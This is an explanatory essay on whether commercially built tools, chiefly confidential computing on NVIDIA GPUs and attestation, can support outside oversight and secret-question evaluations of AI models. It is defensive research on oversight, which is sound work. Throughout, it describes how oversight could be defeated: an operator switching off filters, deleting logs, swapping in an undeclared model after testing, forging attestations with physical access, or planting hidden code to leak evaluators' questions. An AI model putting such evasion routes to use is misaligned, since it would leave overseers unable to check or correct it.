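# When commercial demand builds the infrastructure later used for AI oversight

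## What oversight needs and what customers buy

NVIDIA built a protected area of memory into its graphics processors so that a computer could play Hollywood films without letting anyone copy the decoded pictures. Its engineers later wondered whether a similar approach could keep a customer's data secret during a computation, and their work helped lead to AI chips that can hide data and code even from the machine's owner. Outsiders can now use such hardware to test a secret AI model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google in which outside testers put confidential questions to a Gemini model they could not inspect, without Google being able to read the questions.

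Customers paid for that hardware because they wanted secrecy, and its use in testing came later. Other tools have a similar history. Cloud companies meter their machines to bill customers, model providers keep logs to catch abuse, and software firms publish documentation because buyers ask for it. These practices leave records that someone outside the company might use.

Oversight means that someone other than the people who run an AI system checks what the system is, what it does and whether claims about it are true. The overseer may be a regulator, a government institute, an outside auditor, a treaty partner or a company's own safety staff. The operator, whose claims the overseer may need to check, is the organisation that runs the model or data centre. An overseer who borrows a commercial tool gets what its buyers wanted, which may not be what oversight requires.

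### Evidence an overseer can use

Suppose several governments agree that companies must test every very large model for its usefulness in building weapons before releasing it. An inspector who receives a flawless test report on one model learns nothing about a model the company never mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the inspector's work in two. The first part is to check declared uses of large-scale compute, meaning processing power on the order of thousands of AI chips running for months. The inspector checks whether the models and their outputs were produced as the company claims and have the properties the rules require. The second part is to rule out undeclared uses, by accounting for all the computing time in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

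Evidence therefore has to be complete, and business records often are not. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud providers already collect most of the figures an overseer would want, such as chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic, for billing and fraud detection. But each provider's records cover only its own customers and omit machines that companies keep on their own premises.

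The evidence also has to be hard to falsify, especially for the party with a reason to do so. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, distinguishes two checks that are easy to confuse.

The verifier in that proposal checks whether the other party could have tampered with how the evidence was produced, and separately whether that party's claims are consistent and accurate. Current rules mostly require neither check. In the April paper on hardware, Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, and that none had set up an independent technical means of checking them.

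Ansari argues that evidence is hard enough to falsify if tampering would show, even if someone could break into the hardware, and takes the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections as the model. A seal on a container does not have to withstand a bolt cutter, as long as inspectors can see afterwards that it was cut.

Someone other than the operator must also have access to the evidence, but that access cannot simply mean a copy of everything, because both sides have secrets to protect. A developer will not hand its model to an outsider who might leak it. A tester does not want the developer to see the test questions, because a model that has already seen them may score higher than it deserves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for external testing protect neither side's secrets well enough and serve testers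 worst.

The last requirement, which is easy to overlook, is that the evidence must still exist when someone asks for it. If an operator deletes its logs after four weeks, an investigator who learns of an incident six weeks after it happened will have no logs to examine.

### What a customer pays for

A company that rents AI chips or buys access to a model wants its data to stay private, the service to stay up and the bill to be right. On *Confidential AI Solutions*, a page for prospective buyers, NVIDIA offers protection for data, prompts and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "at up to 98% of the performance of unsecured deployments". The speed is as important to the offer as the secrecy, because few businesses will accept a large slowdown to guard against something that may never happen.

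Larger customers, such as hospitals and banks, also have their own auditors to satisfy, so they ask suppliers for certificates showing that they manage data and security properly. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's list includes two common certifications, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, along with coverage for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. An overseer can learn from such certificates that a company has procedures for access and storage, but they are a poor guide to what a model can do.

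Buyers and overseers sometimes want the same thing. For example, both may want to know that a remote chip is genuine and runs the intended software. Baker and colleagues note that some of the chip features they would use to verify a treaty are already common because they help with cybersecurity. They also warn that the existing versions have severe security problems against a state adversary, and that some chips might need replacing.

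Customers and overseers may both want accurate records but care about different errors. A customer checks a bill for charges that should not be there. A request missing from the bill costs the customer nothing, and a customer who was doing something forbidden would want it left out. An overseer worries about those missing requests. Reliability data have a similar weakness. An engineer can judge whether a service is healthy from a sample of its traffic, but can't use that sample to show that a rare event never happened.

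### Threat models

A threat model states which opponents and attacks the designers of a security tool mean it to withstand, and which they leave out. A shop till's locked drawer stops a thief who reaches over the counter, and its printed roll of sales helps the owner catch a cashier who pockets the cash. Neither stops an owner from hiding sales from the tax office, because the owner has the key to the drawer and can replace the roll. The till works as intended, since its buyers are shop owners, who do not pay for protection against themselves. To rely on the roll, a tax inspector would need one that the owner could not alter or replace without leaving a trace.

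Commercial AI tools, like a shop's till, mostly guard against misconduct by people other than the owner. A model provider's filters stop users who ask for dangerous instructions, its account checks keep out unauthorized people, and its logs help it find customers who abuse the service. Oversight must also work when the provider itself might mislead overseers by switching off a filter, running a different model from the one it declared, or deleting a week of logs.

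Confidential computing, the technology behind the Google trial, is a partial exception. It keeps data and code secret during processing, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the processor features it depends on treat the host machine's own software and system administrators as untrusted. The designers of this commercial product did count the machine's owner as an adversary, but they did so to protect the customer renting the machine. That customer may be an AI company whose conduct an overseer wants to check, and protecting the company from the machine's owner does not by itself make it honest.

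### Ansari's study of twenty tools

Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, studied twenty tools for overseeing trained AI models as they answer requests, asking how much of this technology already exists in commercial form and how much would still work if the operator were dishonest. Six of the tools monitor what a system does, for instance by counting the tokens (fragments of words) in each request. Seven help verify that such records are true, and seven enforce limits, as filters and off-switches do. Ansari chose the twenty from twenty-seven candidates, keeping those that had support in at least one academic work, had vendor documentation showing whether the feature existed, and did not duplicate another tool.

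Ansari collected vendor documentation from Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI in May 2026 and used it to rate each tool as deployable now, near-term (two to three years away), in need of research (five to ten years away) or speculative. "Deployable" means only that at least one major provider runs the underlying commercial technology in production. The rating doesn't cover whether an overseer could trust the results.

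Fifteen of the twenty tools met that standard, and vendors already run them for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity. Of the other five, two were near-term, two needed research and one was speculative. Three of those five would give cryptographic evidence of which model ran or how it produced an answer.

Ansari then rated every tool against twelve opponents, crossing four roles with three levels of capability, of which the highest is that of a state. The roles are the developer who trains the model, the operator who serves it, the user who sends requests, and a person who retrains the model or builds software around it. A tool could be adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The contrast between users and operators is stark:

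| Tools that Ansari rated adequate, out of twenty | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability (state-level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a user | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Against an operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Against the state-level operator, Ansari rated seventeen tools inadequate and three partial. Most fail because a state can run models on its own machines, where the platform's meters, filters and quotas don't apply. The two tools that withstand an operator of medium capability both rely on cryptography. Ansari concludes that "primitives are common, independently auditable and adversary-resistant mechanisms are rare", where a primitive is a basic technical building block.

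The vendors' individual features fit this pattern. Ansari recorded which opponent each documented feature addresses. Ansari labeled all twelve features for metering requests "cooperative", meaning they work as long as the operator cooperates, and listed the user as the opponent for most content filters.

These ratings have serious limits. Ansari did not test any of the tools by attacking them, and searched the vendor documents by keyword, which can confirm that a company describes a feature but not how well it works. One person assigned all the ratings. A second, an engineer from outside the field, re-rated seven of the twenty tools for readiness without seeing the original ratings. The two agreed on five tools, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two.

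Ansari reports this agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The raters agreed on five of the seven tools (71%), and chance would have produced about 39% agreement, given how often each rater used each rating. The plain kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or roughly 0.53. The weighted version, which Ansari chose in advance, is higher because it treats a one-step disagreement as minor. With only seven tools, one changed rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

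A more troubling problem is that nobody re-rated the grid of opponents, which produced the most interesting result. In that grid, token metering and attested enclaves (protected areas of a chip that can prove what is running inside them) both rate better against an operator of medium capability than against a weak one, which is hard to make sense of. For tools not yet on sale, Ansari rated the product that vendors might offer soon. These tools include the enclaves, so one of the two "adequate" ratings against a medium-capability operator belongs to something that none of the four vendors yet offers through its model service. The study also leaves out models that people download and run on their own computers, where no vendor keeps any record.

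The exact counts deserve little weight, but the direction deserves more because it follows from who controls the machines. A meter or filter on a platform cannot restrict someone who runs a model elsewhere, and the platform's owner can switch it off.

### Five questions to ask of each tool

The word "deployable" hides most of what an overseer needs to know. These questions bring it out:

1. Who paid for the tool, and for what? The answer shows which features will get maintenance and which will not. A vendor repairs a billing meter quickly when it overcharges a large customer. It has less reason to keep a feature going that only inspectors use.

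2. Do the buyer and the overseer need the same property? Both may want proof that a chip runs the right software. A customer who wants private data and an overseer who wants to see what happened to those data need different things, and a tool may serve one by failing the other.

3. Whom did the designers mean the tool to withstand? If their list stops at thieves and misbehaving users, the overseer has to trust the operator or add some protection against it. The necessary strength varies: a safety team that checks its own colleagues' work can manage with far less than a treaty partner who suspects a rival state.

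4. Who holds the evidence? Usually it is the company that sells the service. Ansari also judged which tools each kind of authority could use as a primary lever, and counted ten for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for national regulators, five for states acting together and one for an industry that regulates itself. Platforms come first because they own the equipment. A regulator may be able to demand their records, but it sees what the platform kept and chose to hand over, unless it has some way to check.

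5. Do customers also pay for the opposite? OpenAI, according to the documentation that Ansari collected, keeps prompts and outputs for thirty days by default in order to look for abuse, and lets approved customers opt for zero data retention, under which it does not store them. Many of those customers have good reasons, such as a duty to protect patients or clients. But the same market that supports the log also supports exemptions from it, and an overseer who relies on the log cannot look back at what the exempted customers did.

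## Confidential computing on AI chips

Companies have long encrypted data stored on disks and sent over networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone with enough control over the machine can then read it. A secure enclave lets a program work on readable data while the machine's owner sees only encrypted traffic going in and out. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the result as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. An overseer would be a fourth party, which the designers did not provide for.

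### From films to AI models

Enclaves first appeared on ordinary processors. Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM all have versions, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also lists services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many of these products protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. These enclaves were of limited use for AI because the heavy arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and data lost the enclave's protection when it moved from the main processor to the GPU.

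Researchers had ideas for extending the protection to GPUs but could not change the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) mentions Graviton, a 2018 design that altered the part of a GPU that handles commands. Its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed.

NVIDIA already had something close to an enclave, the memory region that held decoded films. Any part of the chip that reads from this region triggers a fault if it then tries to write anywhere else. The one exception is a secured display engine, which may send the pictures to a screen. The film studios' problem was unusual for a commercial product because they wanted to guard against the machine's owner.

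Computation needed a different way out of the protected region, so NVIDIA's engineers replaced the display engine with a small security processor on the chip. Only this processor could read from the protected region and write outside it, and it encrypted everything it sent out. The engineers built this on the Ampere generation of chips, which includes the A100, and called it Ampere Protected Memory to distinguish it from full confidential computing. It kept data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. Microsoft offered it to some Azure cloud customers in a private preview to get their feedback.

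Full support arrived with the next generation, the H100. The engineers asked for the necessary hardware features only late in that chip's development. NVIDIA released the software as an early-access feature in July 2023. The next generation, Blackwell (the B200 and B300), can also protect a group of chips working together by encrypting the traffic between them.

### Who pays for it

The obvious customers for confidential computing are organizations that are not allowed to share their data with outsiders. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, names hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies, many of which could not send their records to an AI provider. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* mentions that its customers handle financial records and health data. An enclave gives such customers something they can check, whereas before they had only the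 provider's promise not to look at their data.

AI developers also want confidential computing to protect their model weights. A developer that runs its model on a rented server gives the server's owner a chance to copy it. Confidential computing lets the developer encrypt the weights so that they are readable only inside the enclave. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a thief would then have to break the same protections that secure users' queries. The essay cites a report on this idea by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs. Because developers want the hardware for themselves as well as for their customers, the feature is less likely to be abandoned.

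Confidential computing on AI chips is fairly easy to rent. Google Cloud, for example, offers confidential virtual machines with H100s (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Apple and Meta have built their own private clouds for consumers. Apple's handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta's processes WhatsApp messages for its assistant.

Adoption was slower among the large companies that sell access to models through an API, the interface that other firms' software connects to. None of the four that Ansari studied offered attested enclaves through their APIs in May 2026. In September the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that runs a model for one customer at a time. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish all the serving software,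 so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data.

OpenAI followed on 25 November, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial of a service called Private Inference. The trial covers a small group of business customers, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. It has not set a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also describes a scheme Anthropic announced in September, in which customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. This determines who holds the stored data, but does not by itself keep data secret while a model processes them.

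A few small providers have gone further and made enclaves their selling point. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that such providers together carry at most 0.5% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that processes about 25 trillion tokens a day. At the end of 2026, an overseer could have obtained evidence from enclaves for very little of what AI models were doing.

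### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests that ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 chips, first with confidential mode on and then with it off. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports similar tests on the B300.

| Workload | Speed lost in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
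| Answering requests, one B200, adjusted software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, four B200s, adjusted software | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, eight B200s, adjusted software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, B200, software as shipped | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

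Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic itself. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes when commands and data move between the main processor's enclave and the GPU, because each transfer must be encrypted and pass through a shared holding area. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU a single command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode.

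That delay is tiny, but it adds up when a model needs many commands for each step of its answer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as outside it. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole sequence of commands in advance and submitted it at once, the ratio fell to 1.04.

Ordinary serving software adds to the slowdown because its programmers assumed that data transfers were fast. It tries to move data and compute at the same time, but confidential mode forces the transfers to queue. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one text-generation test by turning that optimization off. They also found that the relative loss grows as chips get faster, from about 10% on a cheaper Blackwell card to about 26% on the B300, because the computation speeds up and the transfers do not.

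Both teams work at companies with a stake in the technology (Confidential.ai and Phala), and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Still, the two papers agree on what causes the slowdown, and the remedies are mostly software changes. I expect demand from paying customers to bring about those changes for inference (running finished models), because the products described above are sold for that purpose.

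An agreement on large training runs would need measurements from thousands of chips spread over many servers, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. They did not measure transfers between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

### How attestation works

A customer far away cannot see whether a machine really contains an enclave, and a dishonest operator could set up an ordinary computer and call it one. Attestation is the procedure for telling them apart. On an H100 it goes roughly like this:

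1. NVIDIA gives the chip an identity. During manufacture it burns a unique secret key into the silicon, where only a security processor on the chip can use it, and it issues a public certificate to match.

2. The chip checks and measures its own start-up. It verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the device, before running it. It also computes hashes of the firmware and of important settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. The chip has protected storage for up to 64 of these measurements, and later entries cannot simply overwrite earlier ones.

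3. The customer's software requests a report. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the main processor's enclave, opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU returns its identity, measurements and security settings, signed with a key that derives from the identity burned into the chip.

4. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA publishes a set of these with every release of its driver and firmware.

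5. The verifier also asks an NVIDIA service whether the chip's certificate is still valid, since NVIDIA can revoke it.

6. If everything matches, the customer's software marks the GPU as ready for work and releases the data, or the keys that unlock them.

The measurements are useful even though the chip has already checked the signatures, because a signature shows only that NVIDIA produced the firmware. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* explains, signed firmware may contain a known flaw, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, and someone who controls the host machine can change the security settings. The report lets the customer notice an old version or a wrong setting and refuse to continue.

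The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The main processor produces a separate report identifying the software loaded into the virtual machine when it started. A careful customer checks both. The customer also has to decide where to run the verifier, because the result is only as reliable as the verifier. NVIDIA supplies one that runs inside the virtual machine and another as an online service.

### What a valid report proves

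A valid report from the GPU proves that a genuine NVIDIA chip was running particular firmware, with confidential mode on, when it produced the report. The report covers only part of the chip's state. NVIDIA's engineers would ideally have measured every register and all of the memory, but the contents vary too much for anyone to publish reference values, so they chose a limited number of important registers.

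The GPU report doesn't identify the AI model. To identify it, a developer has to write software that checks a hash of the weights before loading them, and the main processor's report has to show that this software was running. An overseer could then conclude from the two reports that a service runs the same model that testers examined. Without this check, a company could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. But a hash doesn't reveal what a model was trained to do, so the check can't detect a hidden tendency to deceive users.

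A report also does not prove that the software in the enclave is free of mistakes. Miller describes how two providers discovered this in November 2026.

NEAR AI runs models inside enclaves with an open-source program called SGLang. One of SGLang's administrative functions can run incoming data as code, and NEAR AI had never set the password that should protect it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach an administrative function and run malicious code. The enclave worked as designed, and a customer who checked the attestation would have received an accurate description of the vulnerable software.

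Phala's enclave, by contrast, could have stopped the attack if the company had used it properly. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. OpenRouter, which had supplied most of Phala's traffic, cut the company off.

Miller also describes a weakness in Venice, a reseller that advertises end-to-end encryption. The key that determines who can read the model's answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider could substitute a different key and read the answers. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed the code four times since March without noticing this.

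### Whom an overseer would have to trust

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's designers assumed an attacker who could take over the host's operating system, install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU from one customer to another, and record or alter the traffic on the cable between processor and GPU. A corrupt cloud administrator could do all of this, and the design gives a customer renting the machine serious protection against it.

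But a treaty partner may suspect the customer, such as an AI company that might be training a forbidden model on rented chips. The enclave hides that work from an inspector too. The inspector can learn about the work only if the company agrees to run software that reports on it, for example a program that records the size of each training run and signs the total.

The operator may also be complicit. Gu and colleagues note that the guarantees cover secrecy and integrity but not availability, because whoever controls the machine can always switch it off. A customer can respond to an outage by complaining or finding another supplier, but an inspector who stops receiving reports cannot tell from outside whether a server has broken or the company is hiding something. Reports from declared chips also cannot reveal work on undeclared ones.

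Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer. NVIDIA creates the secret key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. This is convenient for a bank, because it has to trust somebody and NVIDIA has little to gain from reading its loan files. But a foreign government might reasonably worry that NVIDIA, or the American government, could arrange a false report. The foreign government could not detect this through attestation, because every step depends on NVIDIA.

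Independent inspection of the design would help, but it is hard. Gu and colleagues found no detailed public specification, and most of the components are closed. They had to reconstruct the system from patents, a conference talk and the messages they could intercept between its parts. They could not determine which of two processors on the chip produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents and the talk disagree. They consider this harmless because both processors are inside the trusted area. They are surely right for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but the uncertainty would be a problem for a treaty inspector.

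Large models create another gap because they need many GPUs at once. On the B300, a customer can check the individual GPUs, but Yin and Wang found that the attestation evidence leaves out the software that manages the connections between them and the routing tables it sets up. An overseer trying to determine which chips worked together on a training run would want this information.

### The performance counters

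A GPU normally keeps running counts of its activity. Programmers use these performance counters to find out why their software is slow. Some oversight proposals would use them to check an operator's claims about a workload, such as a claim that a group of chips was answering requests and not training a new model. This check relies on the two tasks making different demands on a chip.

In confidential mode, the H100's hardware disables all performance counters. Detailed counts can reveal something about the data a program is processing, so leaving them readable would create a security gap for the customer. Disabling them makes the chip more attractive to customers such as hospitals, but it also removes measurements that an inspector might have wanted.

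NVIDIA provides a developer mode that lets programmers study performance, and the attestation report shows when it is on. An overseer could ask operators to leave it on, but customers would also see that in the report, and they would be paying for secrecy they no longer fully had.

Later chips seem to have the same restrictions. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling program still starts in confidential mode but switches off its tracing of the GPU's work. The chip's fine-grained timing function became unreliable and sometimes gave negative durations. They describe both restrictions as deliberate, the first to keep protected memory from leaking and the second to stop anyone from inferring secrets from timing. They did not check each hardware counter, so some may still be on. But the purpose of the restriction has not changed, and I see no commercial reason for NVIDIA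 to lift it.

Coarser measurements are still possible in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid could time whole workloads with an ordinary clock, and found that the mode left energy use the same or slightly lower. A power meter outside the chip should therefore still show roughly how heavily the chip is being used. A better compromise might be a meter on the chip that reported only rough totals, though it is hard to see which customers would pay for one.

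### Physical access and the case for inspection

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could forge attestations cheaply if they had physical access to the servers. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope. The researchers point out that manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many people use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Schneier makes the same complaint: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

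A threat model that excludes physical attacks is especially unsuitable for oversight, because the operator under suspicion owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any server unobserved.

The technology is still worth pursuing. Some of the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked belong to blockchain networks that anyone can join with a machine kept anywhere. Since the disclosure, several such projects have started to accept only machines in known, secure locations, or are working on it. This remedy suits large AI data centres better, because there are fewer of them and they are hard to hide. An overseer could list the chips in an inspected building and ignore reports from any others, but would then need a way to check that the chips had stayed there.

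Attestation could also work like the nuclear seals that Ansari takes as a model, with inspectors looking for signs of tampering. They would have to look on the machine or in the building, because a forged report looks genuine to someone checking it remotely. If someone tampered with a server for an afternoon and then put everything back, an inspector who came a month later might see nothing unusual. Seals or cameras would have to cover the time between visits, and these are not part of what cloud customers buy.

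How much of this an overseer needs depends on the opponent. A national regulator mostly faces companies with many employees, any of whom might talk, and these companies would lose a great deal if caught breaking into their own servers. Regulators now rely on self-reported figures, which a company can falsify by typing a different number. Forging an attestation takes a deliberate act with physical equipment, which I think is a large improvement even if the equipment is cheap. Rival states can order the forgery done in secret and protect the people who do it, so between them I would want inspectors on site before giving a report much weight.

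There is also some evidence that outsiders can use attestation without the operator's help. The providers that Miller describes publish their code, and public logs preserve the certificates, so an auditor can later work out what was running on a given day. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, used such material to review dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software from July 2026 onwards. In August it noticed that the administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only one piece of software separated them from outside requests. It missed the two flaws that the attacker later used, but it came close to finding the problem months before the attack, which few outsiders could do for a service whose code they cannot read.

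In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes using enclaves and attestation to run automatic safety checks without giving staff routine access to customers' data. The guarantees would be stronger and easier to audit than those of a written policy. Such a system might make it possible to look for abuse while keeping customers' secrets, but Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle incidents and software updates.

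Each update changes the fingerprint, so an auditor's approval of the old version doesn't extend to the new one until somebody has read the changes. So far volunteers have done most of this reading. Customers pay for the certificate, but hardly anyone pays to have what it certifies checked. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underneath these services, from 2025, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers its private inference.

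## Testing a secret model with secret questions

A bank rents an enclave to hide its data from the cloud company. Two organisations that distrust each other can also share an enclave and hide their secrets from each other. Outside tests of AI models need this, because the evaluator wants to protect its questions and the developer wants to protect its model.

### Why both sides keep secrets

An evaluator normally tests a commercial model by sending questions through the company's API, and the company's servers receive them as plain text. The questions may then end up in the next model's training data even if nobody cheats. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked questions inflate scores, and that the effect grows with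 the amount of leaked material and the model's size.

Even if a company signs a contract promising not to log the questions, the evaluator cannot check that no copy remains. For some tests, any disclosure would do harm. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting on verifying AI development, mentions test questions that contain sensitive or classified data.

The evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on its own machines, which is easy when a developer publishes the weights. Most leading companies don't publish them, because they are expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no case of a company giving an outside evaluator unencrypted weights of a leading model to keep the test questions secret. They add that companies mostly reserve such deep access for people close to them, some of them employees. The public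 would find these people's verdict less reassuring than that of an independent evaluator.

### How two parties share an enclave

Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to explain how an enclave can protect two customers from each other. Two millionaires want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them rents an enclave and loads a short public program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Both millionaires use attestation to check that the enclave is running that program before they send their numbers.

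A model test is harder because the secrets include code. The developer's serving software reveals how the model is built, and the evaluator's grading software may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But if either side approves the other's program without reading it, hidden code in that program might copy the approving side's secrets and send them out.

To get around this, Trask and colleagues propose a list of permitted operations, such as adding two blocks of numbers. None of the operations on the list can send anything over a network. A passage of code may stay hidden if it uses only these operations. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden passages, and the other side reads the rest.

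A test then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. The renter pays and can switch the enclave off, but has no other privilege.

2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and compares it with the software it expects.

3. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or question set, with the right format and invented contents, for the other to practise on.

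4. Each side uploads its real code and its real secret over an encrypted connection.

5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.

6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose in advance, and shuts down.

Who receives the results affects whether the questions and the model stay secret. The list of permitted operations stops hidden code from opening its own connection, but the results still have to leave the enclave. If the developer received a long table of results, its hidden code could embed some of the questions in it. Sending the detailed output only to the evaluator prevents this. But if the evaluator's code can read the weights, the evaluator could use its results to take out parts of the model.

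### The 2024 rehearsal

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the procedure with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used public substitutes for both partners' secrets. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100.

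With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent nearly all the remaining time writing the test and agreeing to it.

Even this probably understates the human effort, because the measured time covered only one call about public material, with no trade secrets to concern a lawyer. The team had also planned to examine how long each organisation took to get internal permission, but it gave no figure. Participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock a browser shows on a secure website.

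The rehearsal also left the problem of secret code unsolved. The researcher who proposed the test could see GPT-2's entire design, which a company would not accept for a model it sells. When the partners in the 2026 tests used a real commercial model, they again found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Faster chips would do little to ease this, while standard contracts and test software that both sides have already approved would help more.

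### The 2026 tests of Gemini

In the 2026 tests, two organizations evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps secret. One was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The other was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, had spent seven years at OpenAI.

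AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

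The enclave was a rented machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and a single H100. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, not from these tests.

Their paper is frank about how the tests fell short of the design:

| What the design calls for | What happened in the Gemini tests |
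|---|---|
| Hidden code uses only permitted operations | Google's serving code contained proprietary functions that the evaluators could neither read in full nor check against the list |
| Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software and compare the hashes | The operating system's source is open, but outsiders cannot reproduce a build because each one needs private signing keys |
| Each side verifies the attestation without relying on the other | Google's own services signed and verified the report |

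Rewriting Google's code to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

These gaps matter more because Google owned both the machine and the model. An enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against the customer, so AVERI was relying on the company it was hiding its questions from. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is a fair description of what Google's staff and ordinary systems could see, but the evaluators could not have proved that the prompts would stay hidden if Google were determined to cheat.

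The arrangement still protected the questions better than an API and a promise to keep them private would have. Questions sent through an API can end up in a log, and then in a training set, through carelessness. Google would probably have had to plant code or issue a false attestation to extract them from the enclave, and it had little reason to risk that over questions for a small model. A government with classified questions would be right to ask for stronger protection.

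The tests required less trust from Google than from the evaluators, because the weights stayed in Google's own cloud, where they would have been anyway. Putting a developer's weights on a competitor's machines would be a harder test of its confidence in enclaves, and would also remove the conflict of interest.

The pilot showed the public that the procedure works, but not how safe Gemini is. Carly Tryens wrote AVERI's report on the pilot. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with some small-scale figures, and that nobody published a score. A comparison with Gemini's score on older, more exposed questions would have been especially useful, because it might have shown how much difference the secrecy makes.

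Secrecy also doesn't prevent selective reporting. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. A developer could do the same with enclave tests, even if each one ran flawlessly, unless the evaluator was free to publish all the results.

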